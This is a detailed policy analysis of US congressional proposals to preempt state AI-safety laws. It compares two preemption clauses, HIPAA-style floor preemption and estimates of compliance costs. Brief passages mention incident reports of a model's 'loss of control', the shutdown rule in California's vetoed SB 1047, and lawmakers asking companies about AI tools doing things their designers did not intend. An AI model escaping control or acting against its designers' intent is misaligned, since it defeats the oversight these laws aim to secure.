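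The expansion of independent verification is harder to judge without the bill text. Trahan could extend the IVO requirement to smaller developers, give the IVOs more to examine, or do both, and the costs would differ considerably. Her deputy chief of staff, Francis Grubar, said in early November that she would seek evaluations of leading models against safety standards, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. He said she would also pursue separate legislation clarifying when companies are responsible for harm their AI systems cause. That legislation will raise the preemption question again, because state law governs most injury claims.

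The Office of AI Security is a response to criticism from the summer. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an August critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that the July bill did little to set up the body that would carry it out. The office would have to license IVOs, write minimum requirements and now also order corrections. Creating it in statute is a start, but it will also need money and staff who understand frontier models.

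Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group focused on technology policy, opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, which the sponsors had revised over seven weeks of feedback. In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan called the group's support "critical" to broadening the bill's coalition. The endorsement makes it less likely that she abandoned the uniform standard only because advocates didn't support it. The elections are a more plausible explanation, because from January she will no longer need Republican committee chairs to take up the bill, as she did in July.

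She may lose Obernolte as a result, since he would be accepting new federal duties without getting a uniform standard in return.

### Which state laws count as stronger

Under floor preemption, someone has to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. This is easy when the laws differ only by degree. For example, a 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident is stricter than a 72-hour one, and a developer who reports within 24 hours meets both.

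Other comparisons are less clear. Suppose a state requires developers to publish their incident reports within a week, while the federal law keeps them confidential. The public would learn more under the state law, but hackers might also learn about weaknesses they could exploit. Or suppose a state requires audits twice a year and, in return, gives companies that pass them protection from lawsuits. Its audit rule is stricter than an annual one, but people who are injured may be worse off. The outcome could depend on whether a court compares the laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

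Congress has dealt with this problem before, in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. The federal privacy rules under HIPAA generally override contrary state laws, but a state health privacy law survives if it is "more stringent." Under the regulations, a state law is more stringent if, for example, it forbids a disclosure that HIPAA would permit or gives patients greater access to their own records. The comparison works provision by provision, so one part of a state statute can survive while another does not.

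HIPAA normally gives a hospital 30 days to provide a patient's records, but California requires copies within 15, so a California hospital follows the shorter deadline. HIPAA can override state laws that offer less privacy. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that it preempted a Florida law requiring nursing homes to give a dead resident's medical records to a spouse and certain other people who asked for them, because the court thought the law allowed too much disclosure.

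HIPAA shows that judges can apply a federal minimum, but a minimum is harder to write for AI safety than for health privacy. A health privacy law that lets fewer strangers see a patient's records is usually the more protective one. In AI safety, openness and security can conflict, as they do with incident reports. Trahan's bill would therefore need to explain what "more protective" means. It could list the ways a state may go further, such as shorter deadlines, more frequent audits or coverage of more companies, and specify how courts should treat a law that is stricter in one respect and weaker in another.

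### The objection that companies would still face fifty regimes

Companies' more basic complaint is that a minimum would leave them with the patchwork they have now. They would have to follow the federal rules and then check every state for additional ones. This is a serious defect for anyone who wants preemption mainly to reduce the number of rules. A national company could end up with more rules than before, since Congress would add a federal set and remove only the weaker state provisions.

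At the December panel, Matt Schruers raised a problem that a federal minimum does not solve. According to Keith, Schruers cited laws that require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or retention of the personal information they could use to do it. Butler's answer, conflict preemption, applies when state law conflicts with federal law. It doesn't help a company facing conflicting laws from two states, or from the same state, unless Congress has also legislated on the subject.

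But the existing frontier laws don't clash in this way. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline also meets California's 15-day one, and hiring an auditor to comply with Illinois law doesn't break any California rule. Each additional law mostly adds work, which costs money, but companies can comply with all of them, and the laws already share most of their definitions.

The companies have also encouraged states to adopt similar laws. Journalist Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed. For that reason, she thought a federal bill modeled on those laws would face less resistance from the industry. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls this state-by-state approach "reverse federalism," meaning that states with aligned laws could establish a national standard before Congress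 acts. OpenAI has an interest in states copying rules it helped negotiate, and the next state could still depart from them. But it would be odd for the company to promote this strategy if it considered having several state laws unworkable.

A federal minimum would probably lead states to align their laws further. Legislators in states without a frontier law would no longer need to write a complete one to give their residents basic protection. Those who wanted stricter rules could add an audit or a reporting duty to the federal ones, using the federal definitions. A few ambitious states would likely do so, and most might do nothing. But a company deciding whether to support the bill can't rely on this prediction of how legislatures would behave.

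Health care providers have worked under HIPAA's federal privacy rules and varying state laws since 2003, so a federal minimum can last for decades without making a national industry impossible. But the comparison with AI is only partial, because most hospitals treat patients in one state and mainly need to know that state's law, while a frontier developer sells one model in every state. National health insurers are a better comparison, and they have to keep track of the differences among state laws.

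Congress could limit the number of AI regimes by adapting the Clean Air Act's rules for new cars. Trahan's office cited the act in June, though as a model for joint enforcement by state and federal governments. States generally can't set their own emission standards for new cars. California can seek a federal waiver to set stricter ones, and other states may then adopt California's standards but can't create a third set. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards. For frontier AI, Congress could set a federal minimum and allow one stricter alternative that any state could adopt. This would give up most of the experimentation that states value, and the 2025 vote to overturn California's car waiver suggests that the stricter option might not be secure.

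The objection seems weak for disclosure, audits and incident reports, where a company can usually satisfy every state by following the strictest rule. It would be much stronger if states began to dictate how a model must behave. If one state required a model to refuse certain medical questions and another required it to answer them, a developer under a federal minimum would have to build different versions or withdraw from a state. A sensible bill could set a minimum for disclosure, audits and incident reports, and a uniform standard for model behavior.

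### The division among Democrats

Trahan's revisions moved her closer to the rest of her party, but Democrats don't agree on what should happen to state law. Some want to protect it from federal interference now and write federal rules later. The GUARDRAILS Act, a Democratic bill against any federal moratorium on state AI laws, takes this approach. It would leave existing state laws in force but wouldn't help people in states that have none. It also couldn't stop a later Congress from passing a moratorium, because one Congress can't bind the next.

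Some Democratic allies are wary of preemption in general. Alvarez (2025) set out this view for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, when Republicans were trying to attach preemption to the defense bill. Roll Call reported that the AFL-CIO, a labor federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union later opposed the preemption in the June draft, even though it also imposed federal duties on developers.

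Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has put more emphasis on what the federal government should do. In October 2026 she published a framework with six principles to address catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). It calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasized the government's proposed role in testing.

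These are principles for later legislation, so they don't displace any state law. Londono of the Cato Institute responded by insisting that a federal framework had to be preemptive, which suggests that critics didn't think Cantwell had clearly offered preemption. Cantwell also led the effort to strike the moratorium in 2025. She could still accept limits on state law in exchange for strong testing requirements, but she would probably demand much more than Cruz offered then.

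Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go further than Trahan or Cantwell. Her proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every 10 years, Broadband Breakfast reports. A company that behaved badly would risk losing its permission to operate, which is a much bigger threat than a fine.

A federal charter doesn't by itself determine how much power states keep over the company that holds it. Federally chartered banks, for example, must obey many ordinary state laws, but courts have blocked state laws that significantly interfere with the banks' federally granted powers. An AI company could argue that its charter gives it a federal right to develop models and that a state audit rule interferes with that right. If Jayapal wants stronger state laws to survive, the statute should say so explicitly.

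Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, has proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in major AI firms. The government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions, Roll Call reported in June. The plan does not address whether states or the federal government should regulate AI.

Other Democrats have been willing to trade some state authority for federal oversight. Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam sponsored the July bill with Trahan, and Amy Klobuchar discussed a similar trade with Cruz and Thune in the Senate. The Senate talks were already in difficulty by September 11, when *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far to go on safety. These Democrats may value a strong federal power to stop a dangerous model more than a state's power to demand another report.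 That position is reasonable for frontier risks, where no state has claimed a comparable power.

### The leaders' plans for 2027

Chuck Schumer of New York, who is expected to become Senate majority leader, said two days after the elections that protecting consumers from energy costs linked to data centers would be one of his priorities, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal. He can pursue that without taking a side on preemption. Zoe Lofgren, who is seeking to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation," which is compatible with either a federal minimum or a uniform standard.

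Democrats have made clearer plans to investigate the industry. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools did things their designers didn't intend. The answers could help Congress decide what a federal minimum should require, since legislators know much less than the companies about how often such cases occur.

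In the House, the Democratic leadership's position may depend on the framework that Ted Lieu's commission plans to give the party's leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, by the end of 2026. Lieu told Roll Call in June that the commission's statement against the Great American AI Act did not represent the views of the party's leaders, and that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency. He objected that she had not built enough agreement, saying, "In Congress, you have to build a consensus." If the commission's framework includes a federal minimum, Trahan's revised bill would be an obvious starting point.

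## Which state laws each preemption clause would displace

Trahan has not yet published the text of her revised bill, so the most detailed bipartisan preemption clauses are still section 121 of the June draft and section 9 of the July bill, H.R. 9925, both of which she wrote with Obernolte. The same six members of Congress backed both clauses, which came out seven weeks apart, but the two would displace quite different sets of state laws. For example, section 121 would displace California's law on disclosing training data, but section 9 probably would not.

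### The June clause and the meaning of "development"

Section 121 would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, states could not have passed such laws, enforced them or kept them in effect, so the clause covered existing laws as well as new ones.

The draft's definition of development, which Bullock quotes, covers what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026), the draft's exceptions would have let states keep their generally applicable laws, common-law remedies (the court-made rules under which injured people sue), any powers the draft itself gave them, and rules on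 deploying, distributing, offering or using AI.

The phrase "specifically regulating" is harder to interpret, and according to Bullock it appears in no existing preemption statute. He thinks it is narrower than "relating to," which would displace any state law with a connection to AI development, but broader than the wording of the federal anti-spam law, which displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. Judges applying the anti-spam law mostly check whether the state law names the forbidden subject, but Bullock expects judges applying section 121 to ask what a state law does in practice.

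His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law stopped states from adding their own rules for running slaughterhouses, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. Although the ban regulated only sales on its face, the Supreme Court struck it down because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." Otherwise a state could impose any slaughterhouse rule by banning the sale of meat from slaughterhouses that didn't follow it.

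The same reasoning could apply to a state law that forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Such a law regulates the offering of a product, which section 121 leaves to the states. It looks like a rule on deployment if a company can comply by filtering the chatbot's answers or keeping children off the service. But if the company can comply only by retraining the model, a judge could treat the law as a command to developers and block it. A state's power to protect children could then depend on how well filters worked at the time of the trial, and most of the evidence about that would come from the companies.

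Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about how far the clause would reach. DLA Piper thought it would leave laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots alone, and American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* described the draft as "largely preserving state authority over AI deployment and consumer applications." Bullock considered it uncertain whether child safety laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act would survive. The Future of Privacy Forum took a middle position, considering laws about how companies offer chatbots fairly safe from preemption unless they require changes to training or testing.

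The middle position seems right. A state could safely require companies to remind users that they are talking to a machine, because companies can do that without retraining anything. But a company may have to change how it trains a chatbot to comply with a law that says the chatbot must never form a romantic attachment with a 13-year-old, and many legislators would consider that law more important than the reminder.

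Bullock also expected section 121 to displace part of a Texas law that forbids developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Texas could still have prosecuted people for making or possessing the material, because the laws against those acts are generally applicable.

The sponsors described the clause more gently. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and "preempt" AB 2013 and part of SB 942, California's training-data and watermarking laws. Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself made no such distinction. States would lose the power to enforce both groups of laws, though only the "federalized" ones would have close federal replacements.

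Trahan's staff said AB 2013 should be displaced because it applies to startups and open-source developers as well as large companies. That is a fair argument for exempting small developers, but the draft would have exempted the largest ones too.

### The July clause and its three subjects

Section 9 of the July bill lists three subjects and forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on those subjects.

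The first subject is transparency, which covers what a developer discloses about how it manages catastrophic risk, how its models performed in tests for that risk, and any model features relevant to it. Third-party auditing covers outside assessment of a developer's work on catastrophic risk and any requirement to get a license or other approval for that work before releasing a model. Incident reporting covers what a developer must tell a government about events such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control.

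A savings clause then protects four kinds of state law:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules for deployers and users, including consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws, as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers about how they develop, train, evaluate or release a model;
- laws that protect minors from harm arising from the use of AI, such as rules on sexual content, self-harm and age verification;
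- rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

The exception for state purchasing could matter more than it seems. California could lose the power to require an audit of every frontier developer but still refuse to buy software from any developer that had not been audited. This purchasing condition is weaker than a law because a developer could avoid the audit by giving up the state's business, but few large technology companies would want to lose California as a customer.

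Section 9 preempts only state rules on disclosure, outside assessment and reporting, so it also leaves states some strong powers. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety framework, which is disclosure, and to follow it, which is none of the three. Read literally, section 9 would let California stop requiring publication and still require developers to have a safety framework and follow it. A state could perhaps even revive the rule in California's vetoed SB 1047 that developers must be able to shut a model down.

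So the clause would displace the mildest kind of state regulation more clearly than the strictest kind. A developer could still argue in court that a state shutdown rule conflicts with the federal emergency powers, and might win. Anthropic's draft bill partly closes this gap by explicitly barring states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

### Six state laws under both clauses

The table applies both clauses to the same cases. The hiring law is modeled on Colorado's 2024 act, which the state has since replaced. That act required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to give documentation to the companies that used the systems, according to Practice Source's *Colorado enacts consumer protections for artificial intelligence*.

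| State law | June draft, section 121 | July bill, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mostly falls for three years, because it regulates how developers assess and prepare models | Disclosure and incident-reporting duties probably fall; whistleblower protections probably survive, because they are outside the three subjects |
| Audits under Illinois's SB 315 | Fall for three years, because they examine how developers manage risks from their models | Probably fall, because third-party auditing is one of the three subjects |
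| California's AB 2013 on training data | Falls for three years; Trahan's office listed it by name | Probably survives, because its disclosures are not about catastrophic risk |
| A chatbot law for children | Unclear; safer if companies can comply without retraining a model | Survives under the exception for minors |
| A hiring-discrimination law with duties on developers | Duties on developers probably fall; duties on employers survive | Probably survives, because hiring discrimination is not a catastrophic risk |
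| An ordinary negligence suit against a developer | Survives, because the draft preserves common-law remedies | Probably survives as generally applicable law, although section 9 does not mention common-law remedies |

Section 9 would displace only part of HB 286, Fiefia's Utah bill. Utah could not require developers to publish plans for catastrophic risk or report incidents, but it could require plans to protect children. The bill's protections for employees who report dangers would probably also survive, because the clause covers disclosures by a developer and not by its staff.

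The negligence suit is less certain to survive than the others. Section 9 covers any "requirement," and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a similar word in the federal medical-device law included duties courts enforce in injury suits. A developer could therefore argue that a suit over its failure to warn the public about a catastrophic risk would impose a disclosure requirement. The victim would reply that negligence law applies to everyone, not just AI developers, and that seems the better argument. The sponsors could settle the question by restoring the June draft's exception for common-law remedies.

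It also isn't always clear whether a law is "generally applicable." *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock 2025) gives the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from unauthorized copies of their voices. The act covers copying by any technology, but legislators passed it because AI had made such copying easy. Bullock found no case that a judge could rely on to classify it. Both clauses would probably leave the ELVIS Act in place anyway, because it concerns the use of AI and not how companies develop it. The uncertainty would be more serious for a law that never mentioned AI but placed most of its burden on AI developers.

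The July bill also displaces state law outside section 9, because its immunity for IVOs applies to claims under state law as well as federal law. Someone injured in an AI-assisted attack could sue the developer for negligence but not the IVO that had judged the model safe. The savings clause would not preserve the claim against the IVO, because it limits only section 9.

### Whether existing state laws impose "new" obligations

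Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote in its summary of the July bill that section 9 is "aimed at" closely related frontier-safety laws, and named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But California's governor signed SB 53 in 2025, and it is unclear whether a law already in force imposes a "new" obligation.

The word could refer to time, in which case states would keep the laws they had when Congress acted but could not pass more. It could refer to content, in which case a state could enforce duties that match the federal ones but could not add to them. Or it could mean any obligation that a state's AI law creates, as opposed to one that companies already had under general law.

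If Congress passes the July bill in June 2027, it could be unclear whether Illinois's audit requirement predates the federal law. Illinois enacted the requirement in 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028. The state would argue that the obligation dates from enactment, while a developer would argue that it is new because the developer has never had to hire an auditor.

The phrase "adopt or enforce" doesn't settle whether the clause would displace existing laws. "Enforce" suggests that Congress had them in mind, but a state also has to enforce the laws it passes later. A state's lawyer could argue that existing laws would survive because the June draft would have stopped states from keeping laws in effect, and the sponsors dropped those words in July. That argument is clever but not very strong, because the June text was only a discussion draft and the sponsors rewrote the whole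 clause.

The way courts read preemption clauses would help the states somewhat. *Federal Preemption of State Law* (Martino and Kantor, 2020) found that courts try to preserve state laws where they can, even when a statute has a preemption clause, and therefore advised Congress on how to write effective clauses. But not every federal appeals court still reads them this way, so the help would depend partly on where the case was heard.

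A court would probably still conclude that section 9 covers existing laws. If "new" referred only to time, California, New York and Illinois would keep their laws while Texas could never copy them, which would not be the uniform national standard the sponsors promised. The summary also supports this reading, although judges give little weight to a document from one member's office when the text is unclear. Deleting "new" would remove most of the doubt, but would also make it clearer to Democrats that they were voting to override SB 53.

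### Frontier models and all other AI

The list of subjects in section 9 refers to "an AI model," although the sponsors presented the section as a clause about the most advanced models. The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 federal law, and that definition covers almost any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, including a spam filter.

The definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower and covers only risks from frontier models, those above 10^26 operations. Most of section 9 applies only to matters connected with catastrophic risk, so this definition should limit the effect of the broader one.

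Suppose a startup trains a specialized biology model with 10^24 operations, and the model turns out to be good at designing viruses. It could help kill thousands of people, but under the bill's definition it does not present a catastrophic risk, because it is not a frontier model. A state could therefore require the startup to publish its test results and hire an auditor. This would let the state regulate a small company more strictly than the largest ones, but the federal rules would not cover the startup at all, so without state rules its model might go unregulated.

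Under the same reading, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could move the boundary between state and federal authority by raising the computing threshold, say to 10^27 operations. Models between the old and new thresholds would leave the federal system, and states could then regulate them. If a court instead read "AI model" to mean that the clause covers every model, raising the threshold would free the models between the two thresholds from both federal and state disclosure rules, which would be a strange result for a law intended to strengthen oversight.

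The drafting is weakest on incident reporting. Section 9 covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and gives examples, some of them catastrophic, but it doesn't limit the term to catastrophic incidents. Suppose a state requires the maker of an AI system for reading X-rays to report errors that injure patients. Such an error is a safety incident in any ordinary sense, and the exception for deployers would not protect the rule because the maker is a developer.

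ARI had rules like this in mind when it warned about laws protecting patients. The state could reasonably argue that the paragraph's heading refers to frontier AI, and that the next item covers "other events" that could lead to catastrophic harm, which implies that the incidents before it are of the same kind. The state would probably win, but only after a year or two in court defending a rule that the sponsors say they never meant to affect.

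Some of this drafting looks hasty. Elsewhere the bill cites definitions by letter, such as "subsection (t) of section 2," although section 2 numbers them. A committee would normally fix errors like these. Limiting all three subjects to frontier models would take only a few more words.

### State laws that cover both developers and deployers

The July bill's savings clause still distinguishes between developing and using AI, although the bill doesn't define development as a whole. A state rule for deployers loses the clause's protection if it also imposes obligations on developers about how they develop, train, evaluate or release a model. Many state laws do this. For example, a law against discriminatory hiring software may require the employer to check the software's results and the developer to test it before selling it.

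Section 9 would not displace a state law that requires a developer to test its software for bias in hiring, even though the exception would no longer protect that law. The section would displace only requirements on the three listed subjects, and bias in hiring is not one of them, so the developer would still have to test its software.

A developer's lawyer would ask why Congress attached the condition if these hiring laws were never in danger, since judges generally try to give every phrase in a statute some purpose. Even if the hiring laws were safe without it, the condition would keep states from using rules for deployers to bring back the audit requirements that section 9 displaces. Suppose a state tells electric utilities to use only AI models whose developers have passed a catastrophic-risk audit. The rule applies to the utilities, which are deployers, but it forces developers to hire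 auditors, much as California's sales ban forced slaughterhouses to change how they worked.

This makes the states' position on hiring laws fairly strong under the July bill, but it was weak under the June draft. Bullock thought section 121 would almost certainly displace Colorado's replacement law, SB 189, even though legislators had written it to be easier on business.

Companies may also disagree about which of them are developers, since many both build and use models. Section 9 defines a developer as any company that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, even for internal use, unless the company is solely a deployer. A bank that owns the model it uses to score loan applications could therefore be a developer. Treating it as one wouldn't displace a state's fair-lending rules, because those rules are not about catastrophic risk.

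### Three years or no expiry date

Keith reported that Fiefia criticized the FRONTIER Act by saying three years is a lifetime in AI. But the three-year limit comes from the June draft, and section 9 has no sunset.

Trahan's office posted a text dated July 22, the day before the sponsors introduced the bill. Section 9, the last section, sets no end date for the limits on states. ARI complained about this, saying that the bill would be "permanently tying the hands of states." LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the introduced version as the latest, so the July text has not been amended to add an end date.

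The two proposals are easy to confuse because they share sponsors, a purpose and much of their language. The distinction matters because the best objections to a temporary ban differ from those to a permanent one.

The sponsors included the three-year limit in June to force Congress to return to the subject, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. In a statement published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, praised the draft for keeping Congress engaged as the technology changed. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment had similarly called for limited federal steps "with an eye toward revisiting the federal-state boundary over time."

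A sunset mainly changes what happens if Congress does nothing. Under the June draft, states would have regained their powers after three years unless Congress voted to extend the ban. Under the July bill, states would regain those powers only if a new law were enacted. Congress often fails to pass AI legislation, so the side that benefits from inaction has a large advantage.

The sunset in the June draft would have helped states less than this suggests, because federal oversight would have expired at the same time as preemption. Renewing either would have required a new law. Supporters of preemption could have demanded another ban on state laws in exchange for their votes to keep the oversight, and the states' advocates would have had to choose between losing the federal rules and accepting three more years of preemption.

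Critics of a temporary ban can also object to its timing, as Bullock did when he worried about the laws it would keep states from passing between 2027 and 2029. Companies complain that after three years of uniform rules, they might have to comply with all the old state laws at once, along with any that legislatures had prepared in the meantime.

A permanent clause gives companies more certainty but makes the law more likely to become outdated. The July bill defines its subjects by the dangers and the kinds of oversight that legislators knew about in 2026. If auditors find a much better way to examine models in 2031, no state could require it, and Congress might take years to act. The federal government could reduce this problem by updating its own rules for safety frameworks and IVOs, but only if the officials in charge wanted to.

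Fiefia's objection is therefore stronger in one respect against the July bill, because its ban is permanent and the June version's lasts three years. But the July ban covers far fewer laws. A legislator who cares most about chatbots and children would lose more in three years under section 121 of the June version than in twenty under section 9 of the July bill. One who wants to strengthen audits of frontier models would have better reason to prefer the June version, because states could try again in 2030.

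Congress could also keep the July bill's federal duties permanent and give only section 9 an expiry date. States would then regain their powers automatically, and nobody could bargain over whether federal oversight survives. But Obernolte would get narrower preemption than he had in June and a shorter guarantee than in July, so he would probably want something else in return.

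## What differing state laws cost companies

The business case for preemption depends on how much more companies pay because state laws differ. Companies must pay to do what a law requires, such as hiring an auditor, and would pay the same under an equally strict federal law. They may pay extra if another state requires something different. A uniform federal standard removes only that extra cost, unless it is also weaker than the laws it displaces. Most published estimates don't separate the extra cost from the cost of meeting one law's requirements.

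### Bills, laws and conflicts

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144 of them, according to the final count in MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Companies have to comply only with the enacted bills. To show the size of the patchwork of state laws, however, Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cited the number of bills introduced, which was then more than 1,100 for the year.

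Only 28 of those 144 laws imposed specific duties on private companies that develop or deploy AI. Of the rest, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 imposed no duties on anyone (one set up a study group in Mississippi), and 22 applied only to government agencies.

Even fewer laws bind developers. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a law-by-law breakdown from that November, lists ten that do and 16 that apply to deployers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed a month later, brings the developer total to at least eleven. Even that count is broad, since it includes an Oregon law that bars nonhuman entities from using the title "nurse."

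Other trackers get very different totals because they define an AI law differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 bills and about 20 new laws, including only those that could affect private companies' AI. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) used a broader definition and counted 159 laws in 2025.

Lawmaking slowed slightly in 2026. By July 1, according to Brennen, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. The number of bills seems to have risen. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), a blog and so a weaker source, put the total at more than 2,028 in April, though this may include bills left over from 2025.

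None of these figures shows how many state laws conflict, the number that matters most for preemption. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) predicted that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws," but it did not name any two laws that conflict. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published the same month, observed that legislators often borrow bills from other states, which makes such conflicts less likely.

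### The cost estimates

CCIA's $600 billion estimate covers gains to the federal government, not savings for companies. Trevor Wagener, the association's chief economist, attributed $39 billion of it to cheaper federal contracts, assuming that uniform rules would increase contractors' use of AI by 20 percent.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Penn Wharton, a budget research group, forecasts that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035. Wagener added that whole gain to the government's baseline forecast, credited all of it to preemption, and calculated the tax on it. This treats AI as adding nothing to the baseline unless Congress overrides state laws. If state laws held back only a tenth of the gain, the same method would give about $56 billion.

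The US Chamber's estimate is hard to reconcile with the study it builds on. That study, by the Common Sense Institute, projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of its 2024 AI law. For the Chamber, Crenshaw and Richards used an economic model to apply the law's effects to the whole country and got a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion. The US economy is roughly fifty times the size of Colorado's, but the national dollar loss is less than eight times the state's.

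The Chamber modeled Colorado's law in every state, so its estimate measures the cost of strict regulation rather than the cost of differing state laws. A federal version of the law would cost just as much. Colorado also replaced the law before it took effect. The James Madison Institute similarly estimates that Florida would lose $38 billion a year if Floridians had to comply with stringent AI rules.

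The App Association (2025), which speaks for small software companies, cited an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. But the EU regulates AI through a single law for all its member states, so this too is a cost of regulation, not of differing laws. A representative of the association conceded to S&P Global that "the full economic impact remains uncertain."

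Privacy law is a better comparison, because states have been passing their own privacy laws since 2018. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, tries to measure the relevant cost by separating what companies pay under their own state's law from what they pay under other states' laws. It estimates that the out-of-state costs could exceed $1 trillion over ten years, with at least $200 billion falling on small businesses.

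ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) assumes that all 50 states pass privacy laws. Crenshaw (2026) reports that only 20 had done so by January 2026, and that most of those had adopted Virginia's approach. He complains mainly about stricter states such as California and Maryland. ITIF put the cost of California's law to businesses in other states at $32 billion a year, or about a third of the $1 trillion over ten years. If AI law develops the same way, most states will copy one another and a few strict ones will cause much of the expense.

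The Chamber also cites a cost of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California, but that figure covers privacy and cybersecurity rules as well as rules on automated decisions. The state's economists expected the whole package to cost about $3.4 billion in its first year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) attributes $2 billion of that to cybersecurity and $835 million to automated decisions.

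Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks official estimates like this one are probably too low. He asked three chatbots to answer as a compliance officer, and two of them estimated that California's risk assessments would take at least three times as many hours as the state had assumed. He called all of these estimates "heroic," including his own.

### Schruers's examples

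The clearest problem Matt Schruers of CCIA raised at the December panel was having to verify users' ages despite limits on collecting or keeping the data needed to do so.

A company can verify users' ages and still obey a limit on keeping data. It can check a user's identity document and then delete it, or pay an outside service that reports only whether the user is old enough, though it will have less evidence if a regulator later asks for proof. The laws conflict only if one forbids a company even to collect the information that another requires it to check. Keith's report doesn't say which laws Schruers had in mind. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not help him much in any case, because it leaves age verification to the states.

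States are likely to disagree more about age checks. They enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, and Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight. A company can either check ages only in the states that require it, which means running different versions of its service, or check everyone and lose some customers.

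Differing definitions of AI products, Schruers's second example, create extra work for companies. California's 2025 chatbot law exempts customer-service bots, video-game characters and voice assistants. A startup that sells a talking language tutor has to determine whether the tutor counts as a companion in California, and then do the same for every state that words its law differently. It could follow the strictest law everywhere, but it would then have to remind teenage students in every state to take a break every three hours.

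The laws do overlap, however. California, Maine and New York all have rules on telling people they are talking to a machine, and one clear notice would probably satisfy most of those rules.

Schruers also warned that services might withdraw from some states. Keith reports no examples from him, but mental health chatbots are a plausible one. According to MultiState, Utah allows them under conditions that include telling users the chatbot isn't human and not selling their personal information. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, including online. A company whose chatbot offers therapy in Utah can't comply with Illinois law by adding another notice or report, so it has to keep the service out of Illinois.

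The company can still obey both laws, and Illinois legislators presumably wanted to keep such products out. A single national rule would help the company only if Congress adopted Utah's approach.

### Why the frontier laws resemble one another

The frontier-safety laws have much less of this variation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scopes of the California and New York laws as identical, apart from a few qualifiers in New York's, such as an exemption for academic research at universities.

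The Washington think tank CSIS compared six state bills on frontier AI with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the safety commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a framework proposed by Anthropic. All nine call for companies to have a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce them.

Only the modest versions of the bills became law, and they mostly require what the industry already does. The main exception is Illinois's audit requirement. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes the shutdown requirement from California's vetoed SB 1047.

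CSIS attributes the similarity largely to the people involved. Few companies can afford to build frontier models, so legislators heard from the same ones each time, along with many of the same academics and advocacy groups. Some state legislators also coordinated their bills.

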